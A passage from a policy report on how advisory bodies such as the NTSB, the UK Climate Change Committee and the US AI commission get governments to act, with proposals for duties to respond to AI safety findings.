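The commission also had a plan for getting that text into law. The United States passes a defence policy act, the National Defense Authorization Act, every year. *The NDAA* (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026) describes it as one of the few bills Congress treats as must-pass. Lawmakers can attach AI provisions that would never get a vote on their own. *AI Commission Approves Final Report To White House, Congress* (Defense Daily, March 2021) reported that one of these acts included several of the commission's recommendations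 before the commission finished its work. The commission then spent its last six months working with Congress, the White House and the Pentagon, focusing particularly on the next act.

Congress enacted some of the commission's recommendations through defence acts, but the total number that became law is uncertain. *U.S. AI Strategy In Gear* (2021), a newsletter article that cites Wired, says that over 190 laws included them in 2021 alone. That can't be right as stated, because Congress enacted fewer than 100 laws of any kind that year. The figure may be a count of provisions or of bills that never passed.

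Section 247 of the act for fiscal year 2022 required the defence secretary to report to Congress on the commission's recommendations to his department. Stanford HAI, a university AI institute, explains that he had to state whether the department intended to implement each one. He also had to list what it was doing and how much money each activity received, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2022, Section 247*. The commission closed in October 2021, so without this requirement nobody would have been responsible for asking the department what it planned to do.

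The commission's success may not carry over to rules for AI companies. It mostly asked the government to spend more and organise itself better to compete with China, goals that both parties supported. Draft text saves lawmakers work, but it won't win over a legislator who opposes the idea. A bill that regulates developers would also look out of place in a defence act unless it dealt with something like military purchasing.

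### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed an ambitious AI safety bill, SB 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. State Senator Scott Wiener's bill would have required frontier developers to adopt safety protocols before training a model, be able to shut the model down, and undergo outside audits. It would also have banned the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the bill would have created a Board of Frontier Models to oversee development.

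In his veto message, Newsom agreed with Wiener that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe to occur". He then convened a working group of experts to write a framework for regulating frontier models, and their report emphasised transparency. Wiener used the group's advice for a new bill, SB 53, which passed by 29 votes to 8 in the Senate and 45 to 7 in the Assembly (Fisher Phillips, *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, 2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025, a year after the veto.

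| Provision of SB 1047 | What SB 53 did with it |
|---|---|
| Written plans for managing catastrophic risk | Kept; large developers must publish them |
| Enforcement by the state's Attorney General | Kept |
| Large financial penalties | Weakened; at most $1 million for a violation |
| A new state board to oversee frontier models | Dropped; the Department of Technology recommends updates to the law each year |
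| Ability to shut a model down | Dropped |
| Mandatory outside audits | Dropped |
| Ban on releasing models with an unreasonable risk | Dropped |
| Duty to prevent misuse by others | Dropped |

SB 53 became weaker before it reached Governor Newsom. Earlier drafts let the Attorney General change definitions such as "frontier model" by regulation. In the final text, the Department of Technology can only recommend such changes to the legislature, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Critics told the San Francisco Public Press that late amendments left loopholes in the state's ability to police AI safety.

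Most of the provisions that survived require companies to tell the public what they plan to do, while most of those removed would have let someone else stop them. SB 53 is still useful because the Attorney General can act against a company that violates it, but a $1 million penalty is small for a company that can afford to train a frontier model.

SB 1047 may have been the bold request that made SB 53 look reasonable, which would fit the fallback model, but the case doesn't prove it. Companies fought SB 53 less fiercely. Dean Ball, a prominent critic of SB 1047 who had just left the White House, told Transformer in 2025 that he was about 75% confident Newsom would sign SB 53. But the working group's report also made it politically easier for Newsom to sign, and he had already said publicly that he wanted some kind of law. If Wiener had started with a transparency bill, it might have passed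 in 2024, and California would have had its rules a year earlier.

### Advice that nobody can adopt yet

Some proposals have almost no chance of adoption when they are published. The best argument for writing them anyway comes from the political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies*. He described three streams that mostly run separately: problems gain or lose attention, specialists work on their proposals, and politics shifts with elections and the public mood. Occasionally the three come together in a "policy window", when a government can pass something it would have dismissed a month earlier. Windows close quickly, so they tend to benefit people who have already written a proposal.

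The US Commission on National Security/21st Century shows how this can work. In January 2001 it warned that an attack on American soil was likely within 25 years, but the Bush administration largely ignored it. After the attacks of 11 September, Senator Joseph Lieberman called its chairmen to testify and introduced a bill based on their main proposal, and by November 2002 Congress had created the Department of Homeland Security. *Three Cheers for Blue-Ribbon Panels* (Tama, 2011) recounts these events and quotes a congressional aide who believed the department wouldn't exist without the commission. That doesn't show the department was a good idea, since a plan written before a crisis can be passed during one before anyone has checked whether it still fits.

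Tama studied more than 50 national security commissions and found that a surprisingly large number influenced reforms. In *The Impact of National Security Commissions* (2012), Tama argues that panels have more effect if they form in response to a crisis, if the executive creates them or if they have a narrow mandate. Like a crisis, a change of government can make reform more likely. George W. Bush rejected the main proposals of the Iraq Study Group in 2006, but Barack Obama adopted them as a senator and followed them as President.

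His evidence comes from security reforms, which he notes are easier to pass because they seldom touch most people's standard of living directly. Rules on frontier AI, by contrast, threaten the revenue of companies that can afford a great deal of lobbying. A ready proposal can also fail when the timing seems right. The Commons business committee published its plan for a statutory AI regulator in the same month that AISI's directors sent Burnham their warning, but he did not take up the plan.

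#### The risks of asking for too much

Advisers who keep asking for the impossible may lose their audience. Ministers come to expect that the next report will be impractical too, and their officials stop sending anyone to the meetings. Opponents can also use an extreme proposal to raise money and organise against milder ones.

The Kerner Commission came close to this. Lyndon Johnson created it after the Detroit riots of 1967, and its report blamed white institutions for the condition of black neighbourhoods and implied that Johnson's own social programmes weren't working. The report sold more than two million copies but didn't change policy significantly, according to Tama. Later presidents were much more wary of commissions they couldn't control. The commissioners may well have been right, and a softer report might have changed nothing either, but they alienated Johnson, the one person who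 could have acted on their report.

A commission on the US federal debt failed in a different way in 2010. Only 11 of its 18 members approved its plan for spending cuts and tax rises. Many people worried about the debt, but there was no sense of crisis. Even so, 64 senators signed a letter supporting similar measures, and Obama borrowed from the plan in his own proposals.

There is some sign of a backlash in AI as well. The San Francisco Public Press reported in 2025 that the big AI companies had started a nationwide effort to limit regulation. SB 1047 may have encouraged them, but they had reason to resist any state that tried to regulate them. The bill didn't end Wiener's credibility with his colleagues, who passed his next bill by a large majority.

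The evidence on both sides consists of remembered cases. Historians write about the ignored report that proved right, but seldom about the hundreds of others that were never acted on. Lost credibility is even harder to observe, because ministers who have stopped listening rarely say so.

An advisory body could lower the risk by publishing one or two bold proposals a year in a separate chapter, which would say that it doesn't expect the government to adopt them now and describe the event or evidence that would justify them. For a licensing scheme, that might be a frontier model that escapes its developer's control and causes serious damage outside the company. The chapter should include draft legal text and a cost estimate. Someone has to update both every year, because a draft written in 2027 won't fit the models of 2030, and the government may have only a few weeks in which it can act.

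## Getting a response and measuring whether advice is used

Ministers can ignore even a well-drafted proposal if nobody makes them answer it. A duty to respond requires the recipient of advice to answer it publicly, usually by a deadline and with reasons. The recipient can still reject the advice, so the advisers don't become decision-makers.

The duty to respond is weak on its own. It needs a deadline, because otherwise a minister can promise an answer and never send one. It also needs to require published reasons for a refusal, or nobody can tell whether ministers doubted the evidence or disliked the cost. A public register of recommendations preserves the record when ministers change, and follow-up reports show whether officials did what the minister promised.

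### The National Transportation Safety Board

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates transport accidents and recommends ways to prevent them, but it can't regulate. It began in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation. According to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025* (2025), Congress made it fully independent in 1974 because accidents may reveal failings in the department's own work. The same law required the department to respond to the NTSB's recommendations.

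*Title 49* of the U.S. Code requires the Secretary of Transportation to reply to each NTSB recommendation within 90 days and say whether the department will adopt all, part or none of it. The secretary must give a timetable for anything the department adopts and detailed reasons for anything it refuses. The NTSB publishes the recommendations and replies in a free online database. For recommendations on airline operations, the secretary also sends Congress a yearly report that explains any missed deadlines.

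The NTSB then grades the reply. The categories below condense the list in the NTSB's *Status Explanation*.

| Status | When the NTSB uses it |
|---|---|
| Open, awaiting response | It has just issued the recommendation |
| Open, acceptable response | The recipient plans something that would meet the aim |
| Open, unacceptable response | The recipient disagrees or is too slow, and the NTSB wants to keep pressing |
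| Closed, acceptable action | The recipient has finished the job, sometimes by another method |
| Closed, unacceptable action | The recipient has refused or never replied, and the NTSB has stopped pressing |
| Closed, reconsidered | The recipient has shown that the idea was wrong, or was already complying |
| Closed, superseded or no longer applicable | A better recommendation or later events have replaced it |

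Under this system, recipients can't decide for themselves whether they have followed a recommendation. The Coast Guard, for example, said it had done what the NTSB recommended on testing civilian staff after accidents. The NTSB read the new policy, found that it required tests for drugs but not alcohol, and closed the recommendation, rating the Coast Guard's response unacceptable.

The NTSB says that recipients have implemented 82% of the more than 13,000 recommendations it has closed. That figure excludes open recommendations, including 197 to the Department of Transportation's agencies and the Coast Guard that had an unacceptable response at the end of 2025. The NTSB closed five recommendations to the Federal Railroad Administration that year and was satisfied with all of them, so the agency had a perfect record on closed recommendations, but another 38 were open with an unacceptable response.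 A Trains.com article, *Investigative report examines FRA inaction on safety recommendations* (2026), cites a journalism centre's finding that the agency had acted on only five of 81 recommendations.

It isn't clear that a duty to respond makes recipients more likely to agree. In 2025 the NTSB closed 33 recommendations to Department of Transportation agencies, which had satisfied it on 27 of them, or 82%. Recipients outside the department, who don't have this duty, satisfied it on 86 of 92, or 93%. But the department gets harder requests. A manufacturer can sometimes comply by rewriting a maintenance manual, as De Havilland Canada did after a fatal seaplane crash in 2022. Randy Babbitt, a former head of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), says in *Up in the Air*, by Featherston, Sterman and colleagues, that the FAA has to weigh a new rule's costs against its benefits, while the NTSB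 can recommend whatever it thinks would help.

Even the totals differ between sources. The annual report counts 113 recommendations closed satisfactorily and 12 unsatisfactorily in 2025, but the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page, updated in August 2026, gives 67 and 9.

#### Fifty years of train control

Positive train control prevents trains from colliding, missing signals or speeding. The NTSB traces its campaign for it to a collision in Darien, Connecticut, in 1969. In 2008 Congress made it compulsory by 2015, but later extended the deadline to 2018 and, for some railways, to the end of 2020, according to Progressive Railroading. By the time the NTSB (2021) announced that it would close three of its main recommendations on the system, it had investigated 154 accidents that it thought the system would have prevented.

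The length of the delay depends on the starting date. Railway Age disputes the claim of a 50-year delay because the 1970 recommendation was only that the regulator study whether it could require a form of automatic control where passenger trains meet other trains. The three recommendations that the NTSB closed in 2021 followed accidents in 1996, 2003 and 2005, a delay of roughly 15 to 25 years. A duty to respond can't prevent such delays, because a regulator can meet it by promptly refusing the recommendation.

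### The Climate Change Committee

The UK's Climate Change Committee advises on carbon budgets, which limit the country's emissions over five-year periods. The *Climate Change Act 2008* requires it to report to Parliament every year on whether the country is likely to meet them. Section 37 requires the Secretary of State to lay a response to "the points raised" before Parliament by 15 October.

This is looser than the American duty. Ministers don't have to accept or refuse each recommendation, give a timetable or explain a refusal. They can also postpone their own deadline by order. In 2023 they moved it to 31 October, under *The Response to the Committee on Climate Change Report (Extension of Period)* (2023), and in 2024 they moved it to 19 December. In *Government response to the Climate Change Committee's 2024 Progress Report to Parliament*, Miliband (2024) told a House of Lords committee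 that he was laying the response on 17 December, two months after the usual date.

Ministers sometimes do more than the Act requires. In October 2025 the UK government (2025) responded in detail to each of the Committee's 59 recommendations on adapting to climate change. The Committee can also comment publicly on the government's response. On the day of the 2019 response, its chief executive, Chris Stark, said the government had "a plan for a plan", according to the Committee on Climate Change's *Committee comments on Government response to CCC's 2019 Progress Report* (2019).

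It's hard to say how much of the Committee's advice ministers have acted on. In October 2023 they claimed to be "partly or fully acting" on 85% of its priority recommendations. edie's *Government rubbishes CCC's recommendations on airport expansions and fossil fuels* reports that ministers were relying mainly on existing commitments to do this. In June 2023, the Committee had found credible plans for only 25% of the emissions cuts the government was legally bound to make. Both figures could be accurate, because a department can be "partly acting" on a recommendation while cutting very few emissions.

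The results in 2026 were also mixed. Ministers accepted the headline advice on the Seventh Carbon Budget, an emissions cut of about 87% for 2038 to 2042, and Parliament made it law, according to Zemo's *Government publishes response to Seventh Carbon Budget + receives approval from Parliament* (2026). But the Climate Change Committee's *Progress in reducing emissions* (2026) found credible plans for only 44% of the cuts needed to meet the 2030 target. Ministers had taken some policy costs off electricity bills, but not enough to persuade many households to replace their gas boilers. Schemes that paid for low-carbon heating in low-income homes and public buildings had closed, and the Committee wanted replacements.

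Ministers seem more willing to accept a distant target than the measures needed to reach it. An AI advisory body should therefore record acceptance of targets separately from acceptance of measures. Otherwise, a promise to "keep advanced AI under control" could count for as much as a working inspection scheme.

### Food and Drug Administration committees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks committees of outside experts to vote on questions such as whether a new drug is safe and effective, but it doesn't have to follow their advice. Zhang, Schwartz and Ross (2019) compared the committees' recommendations from 2008 to 2015 with what the agency then did, and found that it departed from them 22% of the time. In about three-quarters of these disagreements, the FDA was more restrictive than its advisers, for example by refusing a drug they had supported.

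Officials who reject advice are therefore not always giving way to industry, though they are sometimes more lenient than their advisers. In 2021 the FDA approved aducanumab, a drug for Alzheimer's disease, after its advisory committee had found the evidence inadequate, and three committee members resigned.

The FDA and the committees agreed in 78% of cases, but this doesn't measure the committees' influence, because the FDA's staff might have reached the same decisions without them. The disagreements are more informative, especially if we know their direction. A register for an AI body could show whether ministers were more or less cautious than the advisers recommended.

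### Why the uptake rate misleads

The uptake rate is the share of a body's recommendations that the recipient accepts or carries out. Suppose two advisory bodies have the following invented records.

| | Body A | Body B |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations made | 50 | 20 |
| Accepted | 45 | 8 |
| Uptake rate | 90% | 40% |
| Accepted, but already planned | 42 | 1 |
| Changes that the body caused | 3 | 7 |

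A minister who compares only the uptake rates would cut Body B's budget, even though it caused more than twice as many changes with fewer than half as many recommendations. Body B's staff would also learn to recommend what officials already intend to do.

The government's claim of 85% in 2023 has this weakness because it relied mainly on existing commitments. Ministers agreed to nearly all of Matt Clifford's recommendations on AI, but this is also hard to interpret without knowing which ones officials were already working on.

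If a recipient was already complying with a recommendation, the NTSB closes it as "reconsidered" and doesn't count it as a success. The NTSB also rejected the FAA's claim that a notice to staff had dealt with a recommendation. The notice predated the recommendation and left out the safety lesson. However, a measure that a recipient had already planned but not finished could still count as a success.

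Subtracting planned measures can also be unfair, because an adviser's support may save a plan that the finance ministry was about to cut. Body A's three changes might include a major law, while all seven of Body B's might be minor edits to guidance, so comparing the two requires reading the recommendations as well as counting them.

A ministry could make the comparison more reliable by giving an auditor a list of its planned measures before seeing the advice. Each measure would need a budget or a start date, because officials could otherwise list every idea they had discussed and deny the advisers credit for any of them.

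### A fuller test for an AI body

Five measures together give a better picture than the uptake rate. Combining them into one score would be a mistake, because a body could then make up for poor warnings by answering quickly.

#### Accuracy in hindsight

The body can attach a probability and a date to each warning so that outsiders can check it later. A common way to score such forecasts is the Brier score, which squares the difference between the probability and the outcome, counting an event as 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. A warning with a probability of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. The body's score is the average over all its forecasts. Lower is better, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25.

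A good warning may look wrong because people acted on it and prevented the harm. The body should therefore be scored mainly on its forecasts of what AI models will be able to do, because a warning is less likely to change that. AISI's published estimates already allow some checking. For example, its December 2025 estimate of how quickly models' cyber abilities were growing was out of date within about two months.

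#### Time from finding to decision

Response time should be measured from when the body delivers its finding in writing to when a named person accepts or refuses it. Urgent findings should be reported separately, because a combined average would hide how much faster or slower they were handled than the rest. After an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington in January 2025, the NTSB issued two urgent recommendations in March, and says the Secretary of Transportation acted on them immediately. It issued 50 more at the end of its investigation in January 2026, and six months later its chairwoman was still pressing for action (Homendy (2026), in *Statement from NTSB Chairwoman Jennifer Homendy on the open recommendations*).

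#### Changes that would not otherwise have happened

The auditor's list helps here, and so does asking the officials who made the decision what they would have done without the advice. The officials may flatter the advisers or themselves, so it's better to ask several people separately. The auditor can then sort the changes into those that were new, those the advice altered and those officials would have made anyway.

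#### Completion in practice

A recipient may carry out a recommendation and later abandon it. The US Chemical Safety Board, which investigates industrial accidents, periodically surveys recipients of its major closed recommendations to check whether they still follow the recommendations, according to its *Recommendation Statuses*. An AI body could likewise survey developers that promised to monitor their agents. Inspectors can use the test of completion in a well-written proposal to decide what to look for.

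#### Use by people other than the sponsor

An advisory body can influence others without making a formal recommendation. In 2025 the NTSB recorded 356 "safety actions", which are improvements that others made without a formal NTSB recommendation. For example, after a light rail vehicle overran its stopping point in Norristown, Pennsylvania, the operator worked with NTSB investigators and cut the approach speed at the ends of its lines from 15 to 5 miles per hour. The NTSB's definition also includes changes made independently of its investigations, so it can't take credit for all 356.

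For an AI body, the equivalents would be other governments that use its tests, companies that fix a weakness it found, and courts or insurers that rely on its reports. Downloads are weaker evidence, because many people download a report and never use it.

#### What public records can show

Outsiders can apply only parts of this test to AI bodies today.

| Measure | What public records show |
|---|---|
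| Accuracy in hindsight | Some of AISI's estimates; nothing from CAISI assessments that remain unpublished |
| Time from finding to decision | Only cases in which both the finding and the decision have a public date |
| Changes that would not otherwise have happened | Very little, since governments rarely publish what they had planned before they received the advice |
| Completion in practice | Governments' own counts, such as the UK's progress report on its AI plan |
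| Use by people other than the sponsor | Shared testing software and foreign rules based on a body's work, but little about private use by companies |

A new body can fill most of these gaps with little effort if it records the date, probability and intended recipient of each finding from its first day, because nobody can reconstruct these details reliably five years later.

### Which AI bodies can expect an answer

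None of the main AI bodies seems to have as strong a right to a response as the NTSB has. The EU's Scientific Panel comes closest, since the AI Office has two weeks to process a qualified alert, but the office can close the alert without giving the panel reasons. Andy Burnham reacted quickly and publicly to AISI's letter of November 2026 because he wanted to. No one has to reply to CAISI or to the UN's panel, and OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's recommendation without telling the public.

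The US National Security Commission on AI, which has since closed, did better because Congress required the defence secretary to respond to the recommendations the commission made to his department. Congress could use the same wording for CAISI.

Ninety days would be too long to wait for a response to some findings on frontier AI. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete doubles in five months, 90 days is more than half the doubling time. A law could require ministers to acknowledge an urgent finding from AISI within five working days and answer it fully within 30. Ministers would say whether they intended to act in full, in part or not at all, and give a timetable or reasons. The public register could list only the number and date of a secret finding, while a parliamentary committee cleared to read it would receive the full text.

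AISI keeps policy recommendations out of its main publication, so the duty to respond would have to cover findings as well as recommendations. Ministers would then have to say what, if anything, they would do about a test result, and AISI wouldn't have to start campaigning for a policy.

Under such a law, officials who have to answer dozens of points may write the same vague paragraph for each, so AISI should limit itself to perhaps ten formal findings a year. Ministers might also ask for awkward advice by telephone to avoid answering it in public. AISI's directors could prevent this if the law let them, rather than ministers, decide which findings require a response.

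The NTSB sends recommendations to manufacturers as well as regulators, and it records when a recipient never replies. AISI could do something similar now, without a new law, by publishing its requests to AI developers and noting who had answered. It would have to leave out details that could help an attacker. It would also risk losing the voluntary access it depends on, so it might begin with requests that a company has already had several months to answer in private.
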